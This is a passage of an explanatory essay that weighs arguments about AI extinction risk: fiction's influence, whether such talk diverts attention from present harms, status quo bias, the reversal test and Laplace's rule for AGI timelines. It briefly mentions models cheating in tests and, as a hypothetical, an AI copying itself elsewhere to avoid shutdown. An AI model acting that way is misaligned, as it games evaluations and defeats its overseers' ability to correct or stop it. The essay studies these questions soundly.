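The complaint about Bostrom's book is reasonable, and Newport makes a similar one about AI companies today. The doubt that AI would want to dominate, like LeCun's, does not address the argument from instrumental convergence.

The evidence has improved a great deal since Bostrom's 2014 book, but mostly for the early steps of the argument. Researchers can measure how long a task an AI can complete, count how often it cheats, and rerun a break-in with altered evidence. They can't run an experiment on the last step, in which humanity loses control. David Krueger, the AI researcher who wrote *Facing AI extinction*, points out that no safe experiment could settle whether an AI system would kill everyone.

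The fact that an AI catastrophe has never happened is a poor reason to ignore the danger, since a full-scale nuclear war has never happened either. Scientists can still estimate how much smoke burning cities would produce, how much sunlight it would block and how far harvests would fall, because they understand smoke, sunlight and crops fairly well. But no theory of similar quality predicts what a very capable AI would aim at, so estimates of the danger from AI depend much more on judgement.

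### Ideas that reach people through fiction

Fiction has influenced people who worry about AI. Turing's 1951 lecture referred to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that bans machines for fear of what they might become. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea that superhuman AI would bring a "technological singularity", was a computer scientist and science fiction writer. Grba argues that fiction can make scientists attached to a concept whether or not it is valid. But Wiener's warning started from a real draughts program.

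An idea can be true even if it has an odd origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of later measurements.

An idea's resemblance to fiction can still be a reason to doubt it, as the online post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* explains. Most bad ideas disappear before many people hear of them, but bad ideas that make good films survive. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 100 are sound and 100 appear in fiction, and the two properties are independent. Suppose also that people hear of an idea only if it is sound or appears in fiction.

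| Ideas that people hear of | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In fiction | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Not in fiction | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 53% |

Nobody hears of the other 810 ideas, which are neither sound nor fictional. Someone who hears of an idea and knows nothing else about it should give it a 53% chance of being sound. If they then learn that it comes from a film, they should lower that to 10%, the share of sound ideas among all 1,000. Appearing in fiction removes the increase in probability that came from assuming the idea might have been selected for merit, but it does not lower the idea's chance of being sound below the original 10%.

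This assumes that writers choose ideas without regard to whether they are sound. A reader who commented on the post objected that fiction's track record might be better or worse than this assumption implies. If 10% of unsound ideas appear in fiction but only 5% of sound ones do, an idea found in fiction is sound about 5% of the time. If 20% of sound ideas appear in fiction instead, the figure is 18%.

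The example also stops applying once people have another reason to take an idea seriously. If researchers reach a conclusion by studying AI systems, it doesn't matter that a film showed the same idea earlier, unless the researchers took it from the film.

Science-fiction writers seem to be middling forecasters when they set out to forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a research firm score hundreds of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Asimov's successes were the most impressive, because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. The firm used only essays, interviews and other non-fiction, so the scores do not show how often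 the writers' stories came true.

### How stories distort the argument

Fiction can mislead believers too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger of superintelligence, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time, people responded to the subject by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They did not think the films were true, but they cited them as if they were historical cases, asking, for example, whether a clever machine hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

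Yudkowsky mainly argues that a novelist has to commit to one version of events, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. A forecaster can give a 30% chance that a weapon will be made of titanium, but a novelist has to decide what the hero's weapon is made of. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, so someone can be right to reject the plot of *The Matrix* and still have learned almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

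Plots also differ from reality in predictable ways. Film robots often hate people, so viewers may watch for malice and overlook an agent that does harm while carrying out an ordinary task. Film heroes usually win after a long struggle, which can make recovery seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that a film about humanity suddenly dying out without warning or a successor would not be much fun to watch. A film about a government that slowly stops needing its citizens would probably be unpopular too.

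Yudkowsky admits to making the same mistake. Someone had cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

Stories can also prompt people to investigate real risks. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his top general whether that could happen, and a week later the general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The general's inquiry, not the film, was the evidence that military computers were insecure. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

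It is unclear how much fiction changes public opinion about AI. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories distract the public from what AI can currently do, but this was their opinion about how other people think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that describing AI in human terms may make imaginary machine minds seem vivid, but that nobody has established how much this affects the debate.

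### Too strange to be true

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, he then thought of a way to release that power while waiting at a London traffic light. If a neutron split an atom and released two more neutrons, those could split two atoms, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

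Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and in 1934 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later recalled that the physicist Patrick Blackett had told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Physicists found the reaction in uranium in 1939, and six years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The Nuclear Museum credits the book with starting Szilard's fascination with atomic energy, while the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that he regarded it as mere fiction and denied that it had inspired him. Szilard's own recollections suggest that the novel gave him no reason to expect a chain reaction, but that once he had thought of one, he knew from Wells what it could lead to and so wanted the patent kept secret. Wells was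 wrong about many details. His bombs kept exploding for a long time, and he set his atomic war in 1956.

Rutherford was less foolish than the story suggests. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, which is a hopeless way to produce energy. It also cites the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played the idea down. Either way, his dismissal was poor evidence about a method he had not discussed.

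Stories like this one are easy to collect because people remember the dismissals that turned out to be wrong. Many strange predictions failed. The designer Buckminster Fuller expected people to travel by radio one day. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed far fewer. In *Existential risk I don't get it*, Andrew Ng compares the fear of AI to old fears that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

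A prediction's strangeness is a good reason to start with a low probability. Suppose that one strange prediction in 50 comes true. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false should raise the probability from 2% to about 17%. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely should raise it from 2% to about 67%. The 2% already accounts for the strangeness, so a doubter can't use the strangeness again to dismiss the evidence.

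*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* gives one of the better reasons for starting with a low estimate of the risk. The total value of what people consume has tended to rise for 12,000 years, through wars and plagues, and even very good theories often fail in unexpected ways. Commenters replied that machines could keep output rising without any people, and that no civilisation can have a record of its own extinction. One thought that such rules of thumb help in deciding whether an argument deserves attention, but can't replace finding a flaw in it. The post still put the risk of catastrophe at around 60%, down from the 99% that Yudkowsky's reasoning seemed to imply.

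The argument from strangeness is also stronger against some claims than others. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what technology would make possible. Futurists have judged the possibilities better, though they have often expected them too soon, and nobody has been good at predicting the long-term social consequences. These are impressions from reading many old predictions, not a systematic survey. If they are right, the strangeness of human-level AI is little reason to doubt that it is possible, but people should be wary of confident forecasts of what it would do to humanity, whether extinction or the end of all disease.

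Krueger thinks AI researchers, who might seem the best judges of which ideas about AI are too strange, dismissed the danger mainly for cultural and historical reasons. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. Krueger did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime either, and assumed his colleagues had good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he concluded many of them did not know the arguments.

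This is one researcher's account, and his colleagues had good reason to distrust big promises after so many disappointments. It does not show that they were wrong about the danger, just as Turing's interest in *Erewhon* does not show that he was wrong. But if Krueger is right, most of them had dismissed the danger without examining it, so their dismissal was weak evidence against it.

### Whether it diverts attention from present harms

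Many critics are less concerned with whether the warning is true than with the present problems it draws attention away from. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction conveniently lets AI companies avoid dealing with the harm their products already do. Unlike the charge of hype, this could be true even if every warning were sincere. Lennard finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the historian David Brock calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with those of the present.

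Swoboda and colleagues examine four ways talk of extinction might divert attention from present harms: by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws only for future AI. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

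Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do. On legislation, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the diversion argument were right. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with discrimination but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

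Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the effect on ordinary people between February and June 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports their three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent.

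Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
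| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

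The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that fits the diversion argument. It narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment, where all groups also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

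This is good evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read only five short items and gave their ratings in the same survey. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, without having to choose between them as a minister with one free hour or a foundation with one grant would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar point, that the Zurich result doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

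Governments do not seem fixated on extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that policymakers paid less attention to the risk at the 2025 summit in Paris than at earlier AI conferences. The paper supports this shift because resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, but it still calls for governments to develop safeguards as AI approaches human-level ability.

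The two kinds of work also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could worsen other threats to humanity. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods leave people unable to agree on basic facts, governments will find it harder to respond to a pandemic or to a dangerous AI. Even someone who worries only about extinction would then have a reason to work on misinformation.

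## Status quo bias and its use as a reply to sceptics

Doubters who call the warning science fiction often hear in reply that they have status quo bias. The term comes from economics, where researchers have studied the bias mostly through choices about things like insurance, jobs and investments.

### Experiments with students and staff

Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran the first controlled experiments on the bias, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students, mostly at business school, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a sum of money. In the other versions, much of it is already in one of the four investments, and moving it costs almost nothing. Each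 student saw only one version of each decision, so the researchers could compare how popular an option was when it was the status quo, when another option was, and when none was.

| Option (one of four) | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when another option was the status quo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put 70% of a road-safety budget into safer cars | 52% | 18% | 16% |
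| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Teaching job on the East Coast | 65% | 52% | 29% |
| Red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |

Of the 24 options in these four-way choices, 17 followed the same order, from most popular as the status quo to least popular as an alternative to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed up all their results in two equations. If a share *n* of people choose an option in the neutral version, then

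share when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83*n*

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83*n*

If two options are otherwise equally popular, making one of them the status quo raises its share of choices to about 59%.

The students had no money at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. In 1986, Harvard had 9,185 employees in eight health plans, and an earlier study had found that only about 3% switched each year. Low switching alone doesn't show bias, because people may like their plan. But new employees have no current plan to keep, so their choices indicate what others would pick if they were starting fresh. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 12% of those who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986 chose the long-dominant Blue Cross plan, compared with 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The other age groups showed similar gaps. Some employees may have had good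 reason to stay, since they might have had to give up a familiar doctor if they changed plans.

The evidence from pensions is weaker. Members of a large American pension scheme for teachers could change how they divided their contributions between shares and safer investments every year, free of charge, but only 28% had ever done so. Only a third thought their original choice had been informed. However, new members mostly divided their money much as old members did, so inertia was common, but there was little sign that it had left people with a different split from the one they would otherwise have chosen.

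More than thirty years later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the imaginary decisions with Americans recruited online. They registered their plans in advance. One group of 311 people faced two of the decisions, and another group of 316 faced all four. They found evidence of the bias in the decisions about the safety budget, the investments and the teaching job, but little or none in the choice of car colour. They also calculated that the original experiments had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported, so some of the original figures are probably imprecise.

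The bias may have failed to appear with car colours because someone who wants a different colour only has to tell the dealer, and knows exactly what they will get. Someone who changes jobs may have to move house and could end up with awful colleagues, and participants may have imagined such drawbacks even though the questionnaire did not mention them. If so, some of the apparent bias is ordinary caution.

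### Why people keep what they have

The best-known explanation of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Suppose losses count double, and one job is 10 points better on salary while another is 10 points better on location. Moving from either job to the other brings a gain of 10 and a loss that feels like 20, so people in both jobs stay put. Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they found the bias even when nothing in the question suggested gains or losses.

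Regret may matter too, since people tend to blame themselves more for bad results of acting than for bad results of leaving things alone. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby at home during a 15-minute errand but will happily take it in the car, which is arguably ten times as dangerous.

Deciding also takes effort. An employee who wants the best of eight health plans has to read eight sets of rules, and a better plan may not be worth the time. Keeping a plan that has worked well enough can then be rational. Many people probably treat the debate about AI the same way. They know that most predictions of doom have failed and have no time to study neural networks, so they keep the opinion they already had.

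### From choices to expectations

These studies are about what people choose, but the reply to AI sceptics is about what people believe will happen. An employee who keeps an old health plan may still expect it to change, and someone who expects AI to stall may want it to speed up. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence that people expect too little change.

Loss aversion and regret, two of the explanations, don't apply to beliefs either, because they affect how much people mind an outcome, not how likely they think it is. If anything, loss aversion should make people too hostile to AI, because they would care more about what they might lose from it than about what they might gain.

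Other findings do concern beliefs, such as anchoring, in which people start from a number they have been given and adjust it too little. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. A forecaster who starts from what AI can do today may likewise adjust upwards too little. But someone who starts from Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% may also adjust too little, in whichever direction the evidence points.

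The best support for the charge comes from research on exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people who extend an exponential series by intuition guess far too low. Suppose an AI's time horizon has just doubled in four months, from 1.5 hours to 3. Someone who adds another 1.5 hours every four months will expect 12 hours after two years. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will be 192 hours, or 16 times as long.

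This is a real and large error about the future. But people make it only where growth is exponential, and the experiments can't show whether AI's growth will stay exponential. Believers can make the opposite mistake by extending a curve that is about to flatten. Expecting little change is often a sensible rule, and only the record of past forecasts can show how well it has worked for AI.

Availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, could lead people to either underestimate or overestimate the risk from AI. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. For most of the letters, 105 of them chose the first position. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. An AI catastrophe may seem unlikely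 because nobody can remember one, or it may seem likelier because most people can picture one from films.

Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of treating anything very unlike past experience as impossible. This describes some doubters well, especially those who laugh and change the subject. But naming a suspected mistake doesn't establish how often people make it, and giving strange predictions a low starting probability is not a mistake.

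### The 80% figure for normalcy bias

Normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate disasters, seems to fit the charge better. *[LINK] Normalcy bias*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, recommends it as "a useful bias to quote". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, writes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that about 80% of people show signs of normalcy bias during disasters and that the same thing is now happening with AI. One of its examples is the roughly 1,000 people who stopped to shut down their computers and finish other office tasks before leaving the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001.

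PauseAI's source is Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a short article from 2013 that gives the figure as "about 70%", not 80%. The article lists three academic publications and *Time* magazine at the end, but doesn't link the figure to any particular study. Some accounts of emergencies say that 65–80% of people become indecisive or stunned, so the 80% may come from the top of that range.

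Researchers also disagree about how helpless people are in disasters. *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004) starts from witnesses' reports that victims often die despite a reasonable chance of escape, because they behave inappropriately in the first moments. But *Police and safety professionals fall for myths about people’s behaviour in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2013) describes research by John Drury and colleagues, who count it as a myth that most survivors are too stunned to act.

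Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about forecasts. People who study disasters look at cases in which the danger was real, so they don't count the many times people ignored an alarm and were right. If 99 fire alarms in 100 are false, someone who assumes every alarm is false will be right 99 times in 100. Ignoring them all may still be a bad decision, because leaving the building takes little effort and staying could be fatal, but someone can make that decision without misjudging how likely a fire is.

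The situations are also very different. In Gizmodo's main example, the 1977 collision of two aircraft in Tenerife, uninjured passengers sat in their seats while flames approached. They had about a minute to react to a danger they could see. Someone who doubts that AI will take over has had years to think, and informed people disagree about whether the danger exists.

*Normalcy bias*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a better comparison. When a society regularly experiences small hazards, people come to treat them as the worst that can happen. For example, once engineers stop the regular small floods, people build houses on the flood plain, where a rare large flood will destroy them. People who have seen AI make many small, fixable mistakes could be misled in the same way. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because old high-water marks and geology can show that large floods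 happen, and there is no similar evidence for an AI takeover.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias in the strict sense, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their example is a safe and affordable genetic technology that makes people more intelligent. Many people think its effects would be bad overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent instead. Most would say no, so they must think the present level of intelligence is better than one slightly higher or lower.

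It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of intelligence were better than every nearby level, since only a few of the many possible levels can be. Anyone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence therefore ought to explain why the present level is one of those few. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution may have made the human heart about the right size for the body. The metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. A change may also risk a large loss for a small gain. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these reasons applies to intelligence. They accept that some would justify leaving average height alone, for example because doors, cars and clothes are made to fit it.

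*The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof. Clarke also disputes one of their illustrations, in which a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debates whether to become as intelligent as modern people. Bostrom and Ord think the tribe could not have foreseen the benefits, such as literature, music and humour. Clarke replies that its members would have lived longer, but that there is no good reason to think they would have been happier. He adds that people have many biases, which conflict and combine in unexpected ways, so any claim about how they would affect the tribe's overall judgement is speculative. Explaining opinions about AI by a single bias has the same problem.

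### Testing the pace of AI

The reversal test fits the pace of AI development fairly well, because AI could advance faster or more slowly. Someone who opposes slowing it down can be asked whether speeding it up would be better. If they say no, they need to explain why the present pace is best. This is a fair challenge, since the present pace results from chip supply, investors' mood and competition between a few companies, and nobody chose it for the good of humanity.

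Consider four people with different forecasts and preferences.

| Forecast | Preferred pace | Does the test call for an explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | Faster than now | No |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely | The same as now | Yes |
| Catastrophe is quite likely | The same as now | Yes |
| Catastrophe is quite likely | Slower than now | No |

The result depends only on the preferred pace. A sceptic who wants faster progress passes the test, even if their forecast turns out to be badly wrong. A researcher who expects a catastrophe but wants AI to advance at its usual speed does not pass without an explanation. (They might answer that any slowdown would only help careless developers catch up.)

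Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" for people who answer that any change would be too disruptive. Suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and halves the pace of AI, and governments build new factories to restore it. Some years later the old factories are about to reopen, which would push the pace above its original level. If someone who supported building the new factories would not now close the new ones, they seem to think a faster pace is better. If they would, they do prefer the original pace, whatever their reasons.

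Neither test applies to a forecast. If a doubter expects AI to stop improving in 2028, asking whether they think a decline would be better makes no sense, because they never said the 2028 level was good. The tests are also less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, and the arrival of superintelligence would be such a change.

### The same charge in both directions

In 2006, Bostrom and Ord accused people who feared genetic enhancement of status quo bias. Both later became known for warning about AI. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in *The Precipice* (2020) Ord put the chance that AI with the wrong aims causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten. These positions are consistent, because they could reject the arguments against genetic enhancement and still accept the arguments that AI is dangerous. But they show that a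 charge of status quo bias does little by itself to settle whether a fear of new technology is justified. Bostrom and Ord also noted that their opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new.

The charge works in both directions partly because "the status quo" can mean either the present state of the world or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. These are nearly the same for a health plan, but they are opposites for AI, because keeping the world roughly as it is might require governments to stop some of the richest companies, while leaving those companies alone could change the world radically. A person attached to the present might therefore support a ban on superintelligence, and a person who dislikes intervention might oppose even mild rules. Since status quo bias could explain either view, it does little to explain why someone holds one rather than the other.

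### What the charge can prove

Anyone who concludes that AI is dangerous merely because the doubters are biased commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is to infer that a belief is false merely because it has a bad origin. A man might believe that his house is safe from floods only because he can't bear the thought of moving, but the house may still be safe because it stands on a hill.

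The origin of a belief affects how much weight other people should give it. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then hears that an experienced engineer strongly feels it is safe. If such engineers would feel this way about 90% of safe technologies and only 30% of dangerous ones, the engineer's feeling raises the probability of safety from 50% to 75%. If bias would make them feel this way about 95% of safe technologies and 90% of dangerous ones, it raises the probability only to 51%. Discovering the bias removes most of the reassurance, but it does not make AI more likely to be dangerous than the person thought before hearing from the engineer.

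The charge of status quo bias is weaker against arguments than against feelings, because other people can check arguments. Thorstad's figures on the falling productivity of drug research are equally good evidence whether or not Thorstad likes the world as it is. The charge is therefore most useful against someone who only feels that the idea of a grave threat from AI is ridiculous.

It is also hard to know whether a particular person is biased. In the experiments, when an option that half the students would have chosen anyway was presented as the status quo, 59% chose it. If the label put nobody off, about 50 of every 59 students who chose the status quo would have done so without the label, so it would be wrong to accuse most of them of bias. The bias accounts for a larger share of choices when few people like the option. The evidence of bias is also much better for choices like these than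 for forecasts about AI.

### Bengio's explanation

Bengio ignored the danger for most of his career. In an interview quoted by PauseAI, he asks why neither he nor Hinton had thought about it earlier. He suspects that researchers' pride makes it painful to admit that their life's work could threaten everyone. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said, adding that this was probably true of others.

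Bengio describes motivated reasoning, in which people avoid a conclusion because it would be painful. This is not status quo bias in the strict sense, or quite normalcy bias, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser discuss something similar as a cause of status quo bias. People like to see themselves as good decision-makers, so they justify what they have already done and tend to ignore evidence against it.

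Bengio's account of why he ignored the danger deserves some weight because it is unflattering to him. But people can be wrong about their own past motives, especially after changing their minds, and he may have ignored the danger partly because the systems of the time could barely describe a photograph. Even if he is right about himself, his account explains only why he did not examine the question. LeCun, who has as much invested in AI as Bengio, has examined it publicly for years and still disagrees with him.

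PauseAI says it is unsurprising that some of the fiercest deniers are AI researchers. Yet in the large surveys of researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% to 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If pride in their work makes researchers reluctant to admit danger, most of them still admit that much. Bengio is now one of the best-known people warning about AI, so he would find it painful to conclude that he had frightened the public for nothing.

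### Biases alleged against believers

Critics say that group loyalty biases believers. Many believers have the same friends, read the same forums and work for a small number of organisations, so a person who stopped worrying about AI might lose much of their social life. Some critics call the movement a cult. PauseAI replies that it is a large and varied group with no single leader, no rituals and no dogma. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of being a cult, but people can adopt their friends' opinions without a leader or a ritual. Carlsmith's doubt about his own circle of worried acquaintances was a milder version of this concern.

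Another alleged bias is an attraction to apocalypse. The American preacher William Miller persuaded tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by October 1844, and some of them left their crops in the fields. Believing that the world is about to end can make people's own lives seem unusually important, especially if they think they might prevent it. PauseAI accepts that everyone who has predicted the end of the world has been wrong so far. But worry about AI resembles Miller's belief mostly in how it feels, because he derived his date from the Bible, while people who worry about AI can at least point to measurements of what it can do.

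Believers may also have invested too much to change their minds. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe how the aircraft maker Lockheed kept building its unprofitable L-1011 airliner, hoping in vain to recover what it had already spent. Its shares rose 18% the day after it announced the cancellation. Someone who has given up a career or donated much of their income to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it just as hard to stop, as would someone who has spent twenty years building AI.

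These suspicions are about as well supported as the ones against doubters. They are plausible and fit some people, but nobody has shown how much of the disagreement they explain. They are also just as weak when used as arguments about the danger itself, because its size does not depend on why people joined PauseAI.

PauseAI suggests that people call AI safety a cult or a conspiracy because those ideas are more comforting than the truth, and that fear and denial can lead to hostile accusations. This may be true of some critics. But if fear can explain any disagreement, disagreement can never count as a sign that PauseAI is wrong. A doubter could make the same mistake by treating every warning as a symptom of belonging to the wrong group.

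### Signs of bias and of judgement

People are poor at noticing their own biases. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students, most accepted that the bias existed but were slightly sceptical that they had shown it themselves. Looking at how people argue is therefore better than asking them whether they are biased.

One good sign is that a person states in advance what would change their mind. A doubter might say they would worry much more if an AI copied itself to another company's computers to avoid being shut down. A believer might say they would worry less if ten years passed in which agents ran large parts of the economy and none resisted correction. The statement has to be specific enough that others can tell whether the condition has been met. "I'll worry when AI is really intelligent" does not qualify, because the doubter can always say that the latest system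 is not really intelligent. Nor does "the danger will be obvious only when it's too late", because a believer can keep saying it however long nothing goes wrong.

Another is that they apply the same standard to evidence on both sides. Someone who dismisses Hubinger's estimate because he did not publish his reasoning should be equally unimpressed when LeCun calls an AI takeover preposterous without giving a reason. A believer who cites the model that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests should also mention the one that cheated least.

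It also helps if people can say which of the four claims they reject or find most doubtful. Others can then examine their judgement, such as the view that AI will match human experts but governments will react in time. Someone who switches from "it will never be that clever" to "it will be clever but harmless" as soon as the first position looks weak, without becoming any more worried, may have chosen the conclusion first.

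Researchers could adapt Samuelson and Zeckhauser's comparison of new and old employees to look for bias in whole groups. They could give the same evidence to people who formed their opinion of AI in 2010 and to people who have just encountered the subject. If the two groups gave very different forecasts, old commitments might be the reason, although the first group might also know more. The comparison would work equally well for long-standing members of the AI safety movement.

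In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical. Both groups did well by most of these standards and still disagreed widely at the end. Stubbornness may explain some of the disagreement, but the groups had also started from different assumptions about how fast the world usually changes, and people can hold either assumption without being biased.

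## How well has expecting little change predicted AI?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong by decades. Sceptics who assume the world changes slowly can point to many such failures, because most predicted upheavals never happen or happen much later than predicted. That is a good reason to start with a presumption against any particular upheaval, but no one can say how much evidence should overturn that presumption without first putting a number on it.

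### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out one way to get such a number. Suppose an event has had *n* chances to happen and has never happened. Suppose also that, at the outset, its probability at each chance could equally well have been anything from 0 to 1. The probability that it happens at the next chance is then

1 / (n + 2)

and the probability that it happens at least once in the next *m* chances is

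m / (n + m + 1)

AI research got its name at a summer workshop in 1956. If each year since then counts as one chance to create AGI, there have been 70 failures. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for the next year and 20/91, or about 22%, for the next 20 years. Someone who knows only that AI has not yet reached human level can therefore very safely forecast no AGI next year, but a forecast of none in the next 20 years is much less safe. For the period up to 2050, the rule gives about 25%, while the expert panel's forecasts imply roughly 40%.

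The rule treats all years alike, although a few academics with 1950s computers were far less likely to succeed than today's industry is. Its estimate for the next 20 years depends heavily on what counts as a chance to succeed.

| What counts as a chance | Probability of AGI in the next 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| Each year since 1956 | 22% |
| Each year since 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 57% |
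| Each unit of research, if the next 20 years bring as much as the last 70 | 50% |
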